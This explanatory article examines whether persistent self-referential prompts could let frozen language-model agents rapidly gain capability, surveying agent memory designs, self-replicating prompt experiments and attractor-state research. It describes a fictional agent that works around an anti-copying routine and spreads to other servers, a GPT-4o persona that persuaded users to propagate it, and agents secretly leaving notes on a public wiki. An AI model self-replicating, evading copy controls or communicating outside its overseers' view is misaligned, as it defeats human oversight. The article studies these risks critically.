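# Whether persistent self-referential prompts can drive rapid capability gain in language model agents

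## How does a prompt carry an agent's state from one session to the next?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. In most agents, the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change while the agent is in use. The agent can still change its later behaviour by writing text that it will read again. A self-referential prompt is text of this kind that describes the agent reading it and includes instructions for keeping or revising the prompt itself. Since 2023, some writers have argued that an agent that found a good enough self-referential prompt could improve very quickly without further training. This argument requires that the prompt persists, that it raises performance, and that each gain makes the next one easier to find, and an agent can meet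 one of these conditions without meeting the others.

### Frozen models and the context window

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model computes p(next token | x; θ), where x is the text so far and θ is the model's weights. In a frozen model, θ stays constant while the agent is in use, so only a change in x can change the probabilities.

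The context window is the longest sequence the model can take in. A session is one run of the agent, and it starts with instructions and a task in the window. As the agent works, software appends the model's output and the results of its actions. When the session ends, the software discards the sequence. The model's weights have not changed, so nothing the agent found out remains. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

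Keeping one session open for as long as possible does not solve the problem. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, puts the usable context window at about 170,000 tokens and finds that results get worse as it fills. Bhavsar, in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites AutoGPT, a 2023 agent that kept all its plans and results in one growing context. Within an hour it was rereading old plans and redoing finished work, which Bhavsar blames on the cluttered context rather than the model.

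Text in the window can still make a large difference to what a frozen model does. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, through a data-query task. Without help, the agent left out a filtering step and scored 0.67. When given a skill, a written procedure that an AI model had drawn up from earlier attempts, it included the step and scored 1.0. Lin and colleagues chose this single task as an illustration, but it isolates the mechanism because the two runs used the same θ with a different x.

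### Persistent state and the harness

Persistent state is text or code that is written in one session and read in a later one. Spending more computation on a question does not by itself produce such state. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning in Transition* that methods such as sampling many answers and taking the most common one can improve the answer to one query but usually leave the system unchanged afterwards. They treat persistence as what separates learning during use from extra computation.

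Text carries state from one session to the next only if an agent saves it to storage that outlasts the session, software loads it into a later context window (or the model fetches it), and the model acts on it. A lesson from one session has no effect on later ones if the agent never records it, records it in a file that no later session opens, or reads it but does something else.

The harness is everything editable around the frozen model: prompts, notes, skills, tools and the control code that runs the loop. Hou and colleagues divide it into memory, skills and protocols, the rules for how the agent interacts and behaves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same thing the "scaffold". According to that paper, updating the weights is slower but gives more stable, long-term consolidation, while updating the scaffold is usually faster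 and easier to reverse. An engineer can undo a bad edit to a text file by restoring the old version.

Lin and colleagues supply a compact notation. After t rounds the agent is

A_t = (f, H_t)

where f is the frozen model and H_t is the harness as it stands after round t. The model f carries no subscript because it never changes. Any difference between the agent today and the agent a hundred rounds ago lies in H, and a person could print that difference out and read it.

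A round is one cycle of doing tasks, revising the harness and starting again with the revision. In round t the agent from the round before, (f, H_{t-1}), attempts a batch of tasks. For each task it leaves a record of the steps it took and a final output. Lin and colleagues call the collection of tasks, records and outputs the execution evidence, D_t. A revision then follows in two steps:

ΔH_t = e(H_{t-1}, D_t)

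H_t = Apply(H_{t-1}, ΔH_t)

Here e is the evolver, the model or agent that proposes a change to the harness, ΔH_t, based on the old harness and the new evidence. "Apply" means committing that change, for instance by saving the edited file. The solver is the model or agent that uses the harness to do the tasks. One model can play both roles, or a developer can assign them to different models, as Lin and colleagues did to measure the two abilities separately.

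### An example over three sessions

For example, an agent that answers questions about a company's spreadsheets might start with a harness, H_0, made up of two files. A person wrote the first, `instructions.md`, which contains the line "When a task fails, add a line to lessons.md about what went wrong." The second, `lessons.md`, is empty. The same model is both solver and evolver.

In session 1, a user asks for the total sales in March. The agent adds up every row, including the refunds, and an automatic check rejects the answer. Following its instructions, the agent writes in `lessons.md`: "The March sales total was wrong because it included refunds." When the session ends, the software discards the context, but the file stays on disk. The harness is now H_1.

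In session 2, the user asks for the April total. Software places both files in the new context window ahead of the question. The model's weights are the same as in session 1, but the text it continues now includes a warning about refunds, so it leaves them out of the total. The check passes. The agent has nothing to add, so H_2 is the same as H_1.

*Session 3.* The user asks how many customers the company has. The agent counts every row, including closed accounts, and fails the check. As in the March mistake, it counted rows that did not belong, but the note about March was too narrow to prevent this. The agent records the new failure and edits the line in `instructions.md` to read: "When a task fails, add a general rule to lessons.md that would have prevented the mistake." The harness is now H_3.

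Only the edit to `instructions.md` is a self-referential step, because it concerns how the agent writes notes to itself. The note about refunds is about spreadsheets, and a human clerk could use it equally well. The original harness already included an instruction to keep notes, but a person wrote it and the agent only followed it.

In the notation, the edit changes the evolver e as well as H. If e's instructions sit outside the harness, e is the same in every round, and the agent accumulates lessons of constant quality. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments this way, with one fixed prompt template for every evolver. When the instructions are inside the harness, a change to H also changes e, so a different evolver writes the next revision, and it may be better or worse than the last. The agent's new rule could easily produce lessons too general to help, and at the end of session 3 no score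 has changed yet.

Ren and colleagues call self-improvement inherently self-referential and define it as a system's capacity to inspect, evaluate and modify its own optimization mechanisms and operating logic. The edit in session 3 fits that definition well. But their survey also covers memory systems that store what happened for later retrieval, which is closer to sessions 1 and 2. Much of the literature on "self-improving agents" also mixes the two, but a result about stored lessons does not necessarily apply to an agent that rewrites its own rules for learning.

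### How agents in use in 2026 do it

Commercial agents carry state in much the same way as the spreadsheet example. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge into each new context window. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions such as build commands and coding conventions. The agent writes "auto memory", which holds notes on the user's preferences and corrections, on continuing work, and on where to find outside information. At the start of each conversation, the software loads the CLAUDE.md files that apply to the whole project and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever limit comes first. It does not load the rest of the index, and it leaves the detailed notes on disk until the agent opens them.

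Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model may or may not follow a given line. According to Anthropic's support pages, the text of CLAUDE.md reaches the model as a message directly after the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the model may follow files of more than 200 lines less closely, and that when two instructions conflict it may pick one arbitrarily. An edit made during a session normally takes effect in the next one, so the process runs in rounds.

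Codex, OpenAI's equivalent agent, reads files named AGENTS.md before it does any work. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* states that Codex rebuilds its instructions from these files on every run and, by default, stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 kibibytes. A separate feature, off by default, turns earlier conversations into memory files. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex does this in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while, and users can choose which model extracts the memories and which consolidates them, so the evolver can be a different model from the solver.

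Anthropic's "dreaming" feature separates the roles further. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced it on 6 May 2026. Dreaming is a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the memories. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first.

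Chat assistants had simpler versions of this earlier. In February 2024, the software developer Simon Willison found that ChatGPT's memory was a tool the model used to write notes, which the software then inserted into the context of later conversations. In September 2025, he described a different design in Claude's chat application, which started each conversation blank and searched old conversations only on request. In both designs, the model receives information from earlier conversations as text in its context window.

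Some programmers have built loops that repeatedly start new sessions automatically. The best-known is Huntley's "Ralph" loop, which HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates to July 2025. In its simplest form, it is one line of code that feeds the same prompt file to a programming agent indefinitely. Each pass begins with an empty context window, reads a plan from `fix_plan.md`, does one item and updates the plan. Another file, `AGENT.md`, holds what earlier passes learned about compiling and running the project, and the prompt instructs the agent to add a brief note whenever it learns something new. In April 2026, OpenAI gave Codex a "/goal" command, which Willison describes as its own version of the Ralph loop. Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget.

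Huntley's loop gets as far as session 2 of the spreadsheet example. The agent writes lessons and later passes use them, but Huntley controls the main prompt, including the rule about when to write a lesson. Huntley watches the output for bad habits, rewrites the prompt to correct them, and often discards the plan file and has the agent generate a new one. Claude Code comes somewhat closer to session 3. A user can ask it to add to CLAUDE.md, or to audit its own instruction files and propose edits, which it applies only after the user agrees. Ordinary products can therefore already make self-referential edits, though a person usually decides which ones to keep.

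### Three meanings of "capability gain"

When researchers report that a revised harness made an agent more capable, they may mean that the agent scores better on the tasks that supplied the evidence for the revision. This is the weakest sense of "more capable". If the spreadsheet agent had just written down the correct March total, it would have passed the March question from then on without getting better at anything else. Bhavsar raises this problem with HarnessX, a system that rewrites its harness from records of past runs. HarnessX gained 14.5% on average across five benchmarks, but its developers measured every gain on the same tasks they had used to develop the harness.

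A better score on new tasks is stronger evidence, and the usual test uses held-out tasks, which the evolver never saw. Bhavsar argues that only a held-out test can distinguish "it improved" from "it learned something that lasts". How new the tasks are also matters. The refund note would pass a held-out test on April's sales but fail one on customer numbers. Lin and colleagues scored each task before the evolver saw the evidence from it, so no lesson could contain that task's answer, but all the tasks came from the same benchmark.

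In the third meaning, the agent gets better at improving, so it writes a more useful revision than it would have written before from the same evidence. Task scores do not measure this directly. Suppose two agents both rise from 40% to 70% on held-out tasks over three rounds, one by gaining 20, 8 and 2 points and the other by gaining 5, 10 and 15. The first agent's gains shrink each round, while the second's grow. The gain ratio r, which is each round's gain divided by the previous round's, is therefore below 1 for the first agent and above 1 for the second. Growing gains could still have another cause, such as more informative evidence in a later round. To show that the agent had become better at improving, an experimenter would have to give its old and new versions the same evidence and compare the revisions they wrote.

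## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

On 10 March 2023, Alexey Turchin posted an early version of the claim that a self-referential prompt could make a frozen model rapidly more capable. The post appeared under his username, avturchin, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. It describes a few conversations with ChatGPT and warns about where they might lead. Turchin has also published a very long prompt, with its own long-term memory file, that makes a language model imitate his personality.

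### A prompt that prints itself

Turchin begins with a science-fiction character who wakes every morning with no memory of the past. The character keeps a picture above the bed and updates it each day with new tasks and the results of old ones. Turchin argues that a language model is in a similar position, because it can use only what fits in its input. If the model repeated in its output whatever it needed to remember, that output could serve as the next input. But the text tends to change as the model rewrites it, so Turchin first looked for a prompt that ChatGPT would copy exactly.

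Simple instructions such as "repeat this" did not work. One reader objected that ChatGPT had repeated the words "repeat this" when told to. Turchin replied that the output had to contain the whole prompt, including the instruction, because a copy without the instruction cannot produce another copy. Programmers solve a similar problem when they write a quine, a program that prints its own source code, and Turchin's successful prompt used the same idea. It starts with "There is a program which can print its own text", followed by a statement that the prompt is that program and an instruction to print all of it and add nothing.

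If F(x) is the text that the model returns for the prompt x, a self-replicating prompt p satisfies F(p) = p. A useful memory needs more than this. The instructions p must stay the same while the stored information s changes according to some rule g:

F(p, s) = (p, g(s))

Turchin tried a very simple case, a counter, in which s was a number and g added one to it. The starting prompt had a 1 at the front and asked ChatGPT to reprint the prompt with the next number. Turchin pasted each output back in as the next input. The plain self-replicating prompt worked consistently, but the counter sometimes failed. Turchin gave no failure rate, but even rare errors would add up. If each pass succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 36% of twenty-pass runs would be free of errors.

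A larger prompt that described an agent and held some data for it did worse. ChatGPT copied it once, but on the next pass it either replied that the user had just pasted the first prompt again or added an explanation. The self-replicating prompt did not work at all on Bing, Microsoft's chatbot. A reader called Circuitrinos had more success with GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model. Circuitrinos's prompt had a core section for the model to include in every output, a section for long-term memory, and a current number to replace with the next Fibonacci number (the sum of the previous two).

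The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2023) automated a similar test with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The prompt described itself as a recursive function written in English, stored the latest Fibonacci numbers as variables, and asked the model to repeat the paragraph with the variables updated. A short Python program fed each output back to the model. The model sometimes skipped a number, and its sixteenth response contained 2504 instead of 2584. The numbers after such errors were sometimes correct. If the model had been adding the stored values, the next number would have been 1597 + 2504 = 4101 instead of 4181. Konwinski concluded that the model had memorised the sequence in training and did not always recall it correctly. A prompt can therefore appear to make a model calculate when the model is recalling answers from its training.

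Konwinski also had the model calculate the factorial of 11, which required a list of unfinished steps. The model added steps to the list correctly but failed when it reached the end and had to work back through them.

### Persistence without a designed memory

In all these trials, a person or a program carried the text from output to input. Turchin accepted that chatbots could not do this without outside help, but suggested two ways text might persist without anyone designing a memory. People were already posting chatbots' replies on Twitter, which Turchin thought gave the models a form of long-term memory. A memory leak inside the service might also let text survive where it should not. A self-replicating prompt could then appear and evolve, perhaps by Darwinian selection, during the model's millions of daily runs. Turchin thought there would be nothing to observe, because the service's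 power consumption would not rise.

Both routes are possible, but each needs a further step. A post on Twitter affects a model only if software later retrieves it or a developer trains a model on it, and training changes the weights. Turchin describes no mechanism for the leak. An operator can also check more than power consumption. A prompt that spread by copying itself would leave the same passage in many unrelated conversations, and anyone with access to the logs could search for it.

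Turchin warned that if a model discovered a successful self-replicating prompt, this might mark "the beginning of unforeseen capability enhancement". The experiments show that ChatGPT could preserve a short text, but they do not show any such enhancement, since a text can copy itself perfectly and be useless for everything else. The link between the experiments and the warning is Turchin's view that a language model needs long-term memory to be an effective agent.

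### A prompt told to improve itself

The obvious next experiment was to give such a prompt the goal of improving itself, and a LessWrong user described one in a comment under another post. The user was apparently Turchin, since the prompt opens with the same sentences as his. Its text described it as a "self-evolving AI" and had sections for a step count, a plan, an action, an observation and long-term memory. The task was to find a better self-replicating prompt that could become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. On each pass, the model had to reprint the prompt, fill in the sections and improve the plan.

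According to the commenter, the prompt worked like a primitive AutoGPT, "but no big self-improvement has been reached". The commenter does not give the number of passes, a score or a comparison with an ordinary prompt, so this is weak evidence even about the models of the time. As written, the prompt also had the model supply the "observation" itself, and nothing outside the model tested whether the last change had helped. A better model would not have fixed this design flaw. The spreadsheet agent in the previous section at least had an automatic check that rejected wrong answers.

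The commenter still expected a self-evolving prompt to eventually find ways to make the model smarter, though the final prompt might look strange. The commenter added that, to continue any prompt, a large model also forms a picture of the world that includes its developer, the user and itself. If so, self-reflection, replication and evolution together could produce a dangerous system from a relatively simple model. Mikhail Samin, who wrote the post above, doubted the part about self-reflection. Samin thought that current models probably did little to simulate themselves, because doing so had not helped them predict their training text.

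### Selection among simulated characters

Samin's own post makes a different argument. Samin imagines a user who asks a capable model to continue a text about helpful scientists and lets it run for a very long time, with nobody writing a self-improving prompt. To predict the next word, the model has to represent the kinds of people who might say it. Samin argues that generating text could gradually favour the characters, or parts of characters, that are best at influencing what comes next.

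This would not happen with a perfect predictor. Suppose that P(w | x) is the probability such a predictor assigns to a possible world w, characters included, after reading the text x. It chooses the next token t with probability P(t | x) and then updates its beliefs. Averaged over all the tokens it might choose, the result is

Σ_t P(t | x) · P(w | x, t) = P(w | x)

So on average, no world or character becomes more likely just because the text gets longer. A real model has limited computation and relies on slightly wrong heuristics, so it chooses tokens with probabilities Q(t | x) that differ from P(t | x). When Q replaces P in the first factor, the two sides need not be equal. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model reads, so small errors can build up.

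Samin illustrates this with a model that mentions green objects a little too often. When it reads its own text, it might treat the excess as unusual and mention fewer. It might instead infer that the author likes green objects and mention more, until the text is about nothing else. Samin worries that a character's influence over the text could grow in the same way. A character might announce that the next two thousand pages will be its inner monologue, and a model that continued the monologue would give that character more space. Characters that were slightly more aware of their situation and more goal-directed would gain influence at each step, until one coherent agent controlled the output.

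The argument depends on the direction of the feedback, and the green example allows for either. Samin's intuition is that influence would grow, because agents tend to do well under selection in general and characters who understand the process could exploit it. Samin calls these intuitions uncertain and leaves open how realistic the threat is. The argument also requires that the text not get worse over time. Samin accepts that a weaker model could read its own slightly bad text, continue it with worse text, and deteriorate.

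Some people had asked Samin why training would not remove such a tendency. Samin answered that a model does not generate text while it learns to predict the next token, so training does not directly penalise the feedback loop. That is true of training on existing text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, which scores text the model has written. Another reader asked whether people could notice a gradual drift and correct it. Samin doubted that anyone could design a system to avoid every such failure without a much better understanding of minds. Another objection was that the finite context window would limit what a frozen model could do. Samin replied that windows might grow and an agent could keep notes.

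One commenter found the idea entirely plausible but mostly irrelevant. The commenter argued that people would deliberately run a model as an agent, with a goal and tools, long before anyone accidentally ran a sufficiently capable one for long enough. Developers did so with Claude Code and Codex. Samin's argument is also narrower than the claim about persistent prompts. The characters exist only in the text of one session and disappear with it unless something saves them. A change in which character controls the text also need not make the model better at any task.

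### Recursive prompts, AutoGPT and "Agentic Mess"

The idea that a system can improve around an unchanged model is older than Turchin's post. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tells a story about a user who asks a language model for a better way to get paperclips. The model, which has no memory and no goals of its own, returns a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

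The user in the story does not run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have followed. One copy of the model finds that the copies are poorly coordinated and proposes fixes. To apply them, another copy has to recreate the parent program, producing what Veedrac calls a "recursive quine of sorts". Later, one branch starts to record results in a database on disk, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down. The underlying model does not get smarter. Veedrac writes that the system "is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". In the notation of the previous section, f stays the same and H changes.

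Konwinski credits the story in *Optimality is the tiger* with exploring recursive prompts in detail, but the story is a thought experiment. It generously assumes a model with better intuition than any human who has ever lived, and programs that recover from their own errors. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy complained that the author had started from an intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and then phrased it as an argument.

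In 2023, AutoGPT made such ideas seem much more achievable. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards built it around GPT-4, which generated, ordered and carried out tasks with the help of an external memory. That June, the personal blog post *agi prediction* (2023) suggested that AutoGPT and a similar system called Reflexion might already be AGI. It argued that because they could write to memory and later prompts included those memories, "they should be able to learn basically anything". This argument treats storing information as learning, but AutoGPT often redid finished work despite its memory.

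The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more careful in *On AutoGPT*. He found that AutoGPT had accomplished almost nothing so far and predicted that such agents would remain "severely limited" in the short term. He expected the successful ones to handle bounded tasks with a set of known tricks and a lot of human checking, and to perform much better with the next generation of models. He also expected large gains from better memory, planning and tools, mainly because many people would be working on them. Neither better models nor this development work requires an agent to improve itself.

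A reader of the essay came closer to the claim. GPT-4 had been able to write the code that turned it into an agent. The reader asked what would happen if that agent was more capable than GPT-4 alone and built another agent, which then built another. Someone replied that the program was BabyAGI, which was simpler and even less capable than AutoGPT. The first step of the argument was therefore unsupported, because nobody had shown that the agent was better than GPT-4 alone at building agents.

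Another forum user argued that no wrapper of this kind would ever be enough, because a model's real thinking happens inside each pass through the network, and the written monologue in which AutoGPT "thinks" is a much weaker process. If the model were already AGI, the user argued, even a crude wrapper would have worked. This objection is hard to reconcile with the fact that written instructions can improve a frozen model's results, as in Lin and colleagues' data-query example. It is stronger against the idea that better instructions alone could produce general intelligence.

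The most detailed scenario of the period is a fictional story, *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023). In it, open-source developers build an agent that can edit its own "core loop", the sequence of prompts it sends to a language model. *Agentic Mess* states that the agent could improve itself through such edits without any change to the model's parameters. In a closed test with a mid-sized model, the agent's benchmark scores rise slowly. They jump when the developers connect it to a network of other agents and better models, then rise more gradually again.

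Even in this story, the agent gains more from access to outside help than from its own revisions. The danger comes from the agent copying itself. The developers have included a routine to prevent this, but the agent treats the resulting error as a bug and works around it. The copies spread to other servers, and attempts to delete them miss those that are hardest to find. In a comment, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that open-source models of the time were not smart enough to start such a process and that the best systems would probably be in large laboratories. Von Wendt agreed and said the group had not chosen the scenario as the most likely one. The group also acknowledged that it was speculating about how far such self-improvement could go.

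### Four steps that need separate tests

These sources are arguments, stories and toy trials. The trials used ChatGPT in its first months, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, all of which newer models have surpassed. The older models' failures to count or to copy a long prompt are therefore poor evidence about agents in 2026. But no trial from the period measured a rise in capability either. Turchin warned that such text can arise without anyone designing it, which adds a fourth condition to the three already named: that the text persists, that it raises capability and that the rise feeds on itself.

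An experimenter can test persistence by running an agent for many sessions and checking whether the text survives, whether the stored information stays correct, and whether it still affects what the agent does. Persistence was Turchin's main technical problem because ChatGPT had to reproduce its whole memory on every pass. Agents that save files to disk have largely removed this problem, since software can reload an instruction unchanged a thousand times without the model having to copy it. The text can still drift if the agent keeps rewriting the file.

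The 2023 trials do not show whether such text can arise without being designed, because people wrote every prompt. A proper test would start from text with no instruction to copy anything and look for self-copying passages, as researchers have since done. The answer affects how likely a rapid gain is to surprise people, but not whether one is possible, since a developer could write the necessary prompt on purpose.

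Testing whether the text raises capability requires held-out tasks, because the text's survival doesn't show that it improves performance. A chain letter spreads because it persuades people to copy it, whether or not its contents are true, and a self-replicating prompt could spread the same way. The prompt might even lower performance, since every line that protects it leaves less space for the task.

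To test whether each gain in capability helps produce the next, the experimenter also has to keep the model, the tools and the computing budget fixed. Otherwise the gains could come from a new model or a human programmer, as Mowshowitz expected most of AutoGPT's progress to. Even if the gain ratio stays above 1, its practical importance depends on how long each round takes. If a round takes a week, people have time to read and undo the changes, but if it takes a minute, the agent can complete hundreds of rounds before anyone looks.

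## Do prompts that preserve themselves arise without being designed?

Turchin and others wrote the self-replicating prompts of 2023 by hand. Researchers have since started with ordinary or random text instead, feeding a model's output back to it and looking for passages that begin to copy themselves. Small models often produce such passages within a few dozen steps. The text that survives is mostly polite filler, and none of these experiments measured a gain in capability.

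### Small models that read their own output

Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, tested three small open models: Qwen (0.5 billion parameters), TinyDolphin (1.1 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Their work appeared in the 2024 proceedings of an artificial-life conference. In the simplest set-up, the monologue, a model M receives a text and its response becomes the next prompt:

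x_{t+1} = M(x_t)

The model sees only the latest text. In the measured runs, a model generated the first text without any input, so nobody had asked for a copy.

A loop can pass through several texts before it returns to the first. Stenzel and colleagues therefore counted a run as converged once the same text had appeared at least four times at a regular interval, whatever came in between. They ran each model 15 times. Qwen took a median of 13 steps to converge and TinyDolphin took 21, while Mistral lasted 191 steps on average. Mistral often nearly met the criterion and then stopped repeating, because every step used a new random seed. The paper reports how quickly the models converged but not what share of runs did so. It suggests that larger models take longer to converge, but a comparison of three models from three developers is weak evidence for that.

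The paper's hand-picked examples show what kinds of text persist. TinyDolphin received a string of random characters, asked for clarification, and within a few steps was answering its own offers of help with more offers of help. Mistral started from a question about whether AI would take over the world. By step 119 it was repeatedly rewriting one paragraph about ethical collaboration, changing "essential" to "vital" without changing the meaning.

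A monologue contains only one text at a time, so no text competes with another. Stenzel and colleagues created something closer to competition in a "soup", a small population of prompts. At each step, a randomly chosen model rewrote one prompt while reading one or more of the others. With five prompts and the two smallest models, the prompts became almost identical but rarely matched exactly. TinyDolphin put a space at the start of every output, and Qwen removed spaces and added a line break, so the prompts kept differing by about two characters.

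In soups with all three models, the least capable, TinyDolphin, had a large influence. It answered in English whatever the language of the prompt, and a multilingual population soon became entirely English. Another soup began with passages from a declaration of human rights, but more than 900 messages later, the messages were about a mistake in CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

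### Why the loops form

If a model always picks the most probable token and its output has a maximum length, some repetition is mathematically certain, because the model can produce only a finite number of texts. The sequence must eventually return to an earlier text, and from then on it repeats forever. But with a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of L, there are about V^L possible texts. That is far too many for this argument to explain a loop after 13 steps, so fast convergence requires a tendency to copy.

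Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found such a tendency in small models and traced it to particular components. They had six models each respond to their own previous answer ten times, collected the 384 final texts, and gave each text to a range of models as a fresh prompt. At temperature 1, where models choose tokens fairly randomly, fewer than 1% of responses began with a complete copy of the prompt. At temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 13.5% across models. The test misses loops that pass through a second text, which Stenzel and colleagues would have counted.

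Okulska and colleagues then took prompts that the models had not copied and forced each answer to start with the prompt's first five tokens. Google's Gemma 3n then copied at least 40% of the prompt in about 40% of cases. The cause appears to be "induction heads", parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. When the researchers switched off the 16 heads that copied most strongly, Gemma's echo rate fell from 5% to zero, while switching off 16 random heads barely changed it. Induction heads work on any text, so a model can copy a passage even if it contains nothing of value.

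Models can fall into such loops without being trained as assistants. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, which had learned only to continue text, converse with each other. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models began repeating themselves within 25 exchanges. One conversation opened with a remark about train stations at night and ended as a list of local shops and offices that the speaker liked to visit. Assistant training may determine what a loop is about, since the chat models in the monologues mostly repeated offers of help.

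Deliberately designed replicators can be harder to sustain than this filler. The blog post *Quines in LLM* (2024) presents a handwritten prompt with explicit instructions to reproduce it, but models sometimes added other output even when the instructions were redundant. The post also looks for text that survives conversion into an image and back. One candidate is "A solid black square on a pure white background", which gives an image model few details to get wrong.

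### Styles and seed prompts in newer models

Larger models tend to settle into a particular way of speaking. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every model, the distance from its final responses to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among its own (both measured in squared distances). The pattern remained when the models were not assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected models ended with similar responses.

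The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. Ko and Geiping recount that in at least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four newer models, one each from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, reached this state before the midpoint of a dialogue and did not leave it. The Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also classified the conversations, including its own. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's positive tone with a slightly stronger one, much like Samin's model that mentions green objects too often.

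A shared style can make two conversations sound alike, but it works poorly as the kind of memory Turchin had in mind because it cannot preserve a particular instruction or a fact about a task.

Exact loops also depend on training. A LessWrong post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of many models. At one stage in the training of OLMo, an open model, every conversation locked into two messages that alternated word for word. After later training, the conversations were much more varied. GPT-5.2 tended to drift into designing elaborate systems, and it had produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22 even when the system prompt told it not to design systems. One commenter compressed the transcripts as a rough measure of repetition. Transcripts from Trinity Large, an open model, shrank 57-fold, compared with 11- or 12-fold for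 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The same post contains the closest thing to an undesigned self-replicating prompt. In an open-ended conversation, Grok and Claude invented a colour that stood for recognition between AIs, wrote a covenant in its honour, and, without being asked by the experimenter, composed a "self-propagating" seed prompt to pass the idea on. Writing such a prompt is much easier than getting it to spread, and the post gives no sign that this one ever reached another session. The conversation moved on to rituals and then to silence. The models' training data may also have included the idea of such prompts.

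### A persona that directed its own copying

Text can also spread through people. In 2025, some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o shared prompts that made the model take on an "awakened" persona. This persona spoke mystically about its own identity and sometimes persuaded users to pass such prompts on. OpenAI suppressed the trend by training against these personas, sending suspicious conversations to another model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat application.

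An experiment described on LessWrong tested whether a persona of this kind could direct its own copying if it had better tools. The researchers took the persona's prompt from Reddit and trained a copy of GPT-4o to support the persona. They then gave the persona help from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and access to a training service. The persona specified what a successor should preserve, and the researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on conversations that followed those specifications.

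To test how similar the copies were, the original persona saw its own answer and a copy's for each of 50 questions and tried to identify its own. With a perfect copy, the persona would be right about half the time. It was right 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama. With only 50 questions, a score of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%, so the test could have missed a considerable difference.

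Both copies also had the persona's prompt during this test. When the researchers removed it from the new GPT-4o, the original identified itself 98% of the time. Against an ordinary GPT-4o that had the prompt but no extra training, the original chose its own answer only 22% of the time. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the persona could tell the two apart but usually mistook the imitation for itself. Much of the likeness therefore came from the prompt, which anyone can copy and paste.

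The training did have some effect. Without the prompt, the models rated how much they would like to have the persona's identity and each of six others, on a scale from −2 to +2. The persona's rating minus the average of the other six rose from −1.08 in the ordinary GPT-4o to +1.38 in the trained copy. In Llama, the difference rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

This result is weak evidence about frozen models, because the copying changed the weights. The experimenters also chose the goal, supplied the equipment and ran the training, and they did not test whether the copies were better at any task. *From Text to Life* (2024) distinguishes a system that copies itself or its components from one that copies patterns in its output. The loops in small models are copied patterns, while the persona experiment comes somewhat closer to copying a system. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) comes closer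 still, with programs that each train a small language model to output the program's own text, but there too people set replication as the task.

### How long a copied text lasts

Suppose that each session passes on the working content of a prompt with probability q, independently of the other sessions. The chance that the content survives n sessions is

q^n

If a prompt has a probability q = 0.99 of surviving each session, about 37% of prompts survive 100 sessions, and half have failed by session 69. With q = 0.999, about 90% survive 100 sessions. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 sessions, a prompt can fail only about once in 9,500 copies. A model that has to retype its memory will have difficulty achieving that reliability, especially if the memory is long.

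With a saved file, q is almost 1, so memory features such as those in Claude Code and Codex provide persistence by design. But if an agent regularly summarises its notes, each summary is another imperfect copy, and q falls again.

Making many copies can also compensate for poor copying. If a prompt reaches m new sessions and each keeps it in working form with probability q, it leaves mq working copies on average. A prompt that reaches 30 people, each with a 5% chance of passing it on to another 30, leaves an average of 1.5 working copies per generation. Because that average is above one, the prompt can spread even though 95% of attempts fail. The personas of 2025 had this advantage over Turchin's prompt, which he pasted back into one conversation at a time.

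Agents sometimes create persistence that nobody planned. In Meta's Hyperagents experiments, some agents built their own memory. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents left notes for one another on a little-used public wiki for about two months in 2026. Neither that article nor Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports any measured growth in the agents' capability.

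### Being copied is different from being useful

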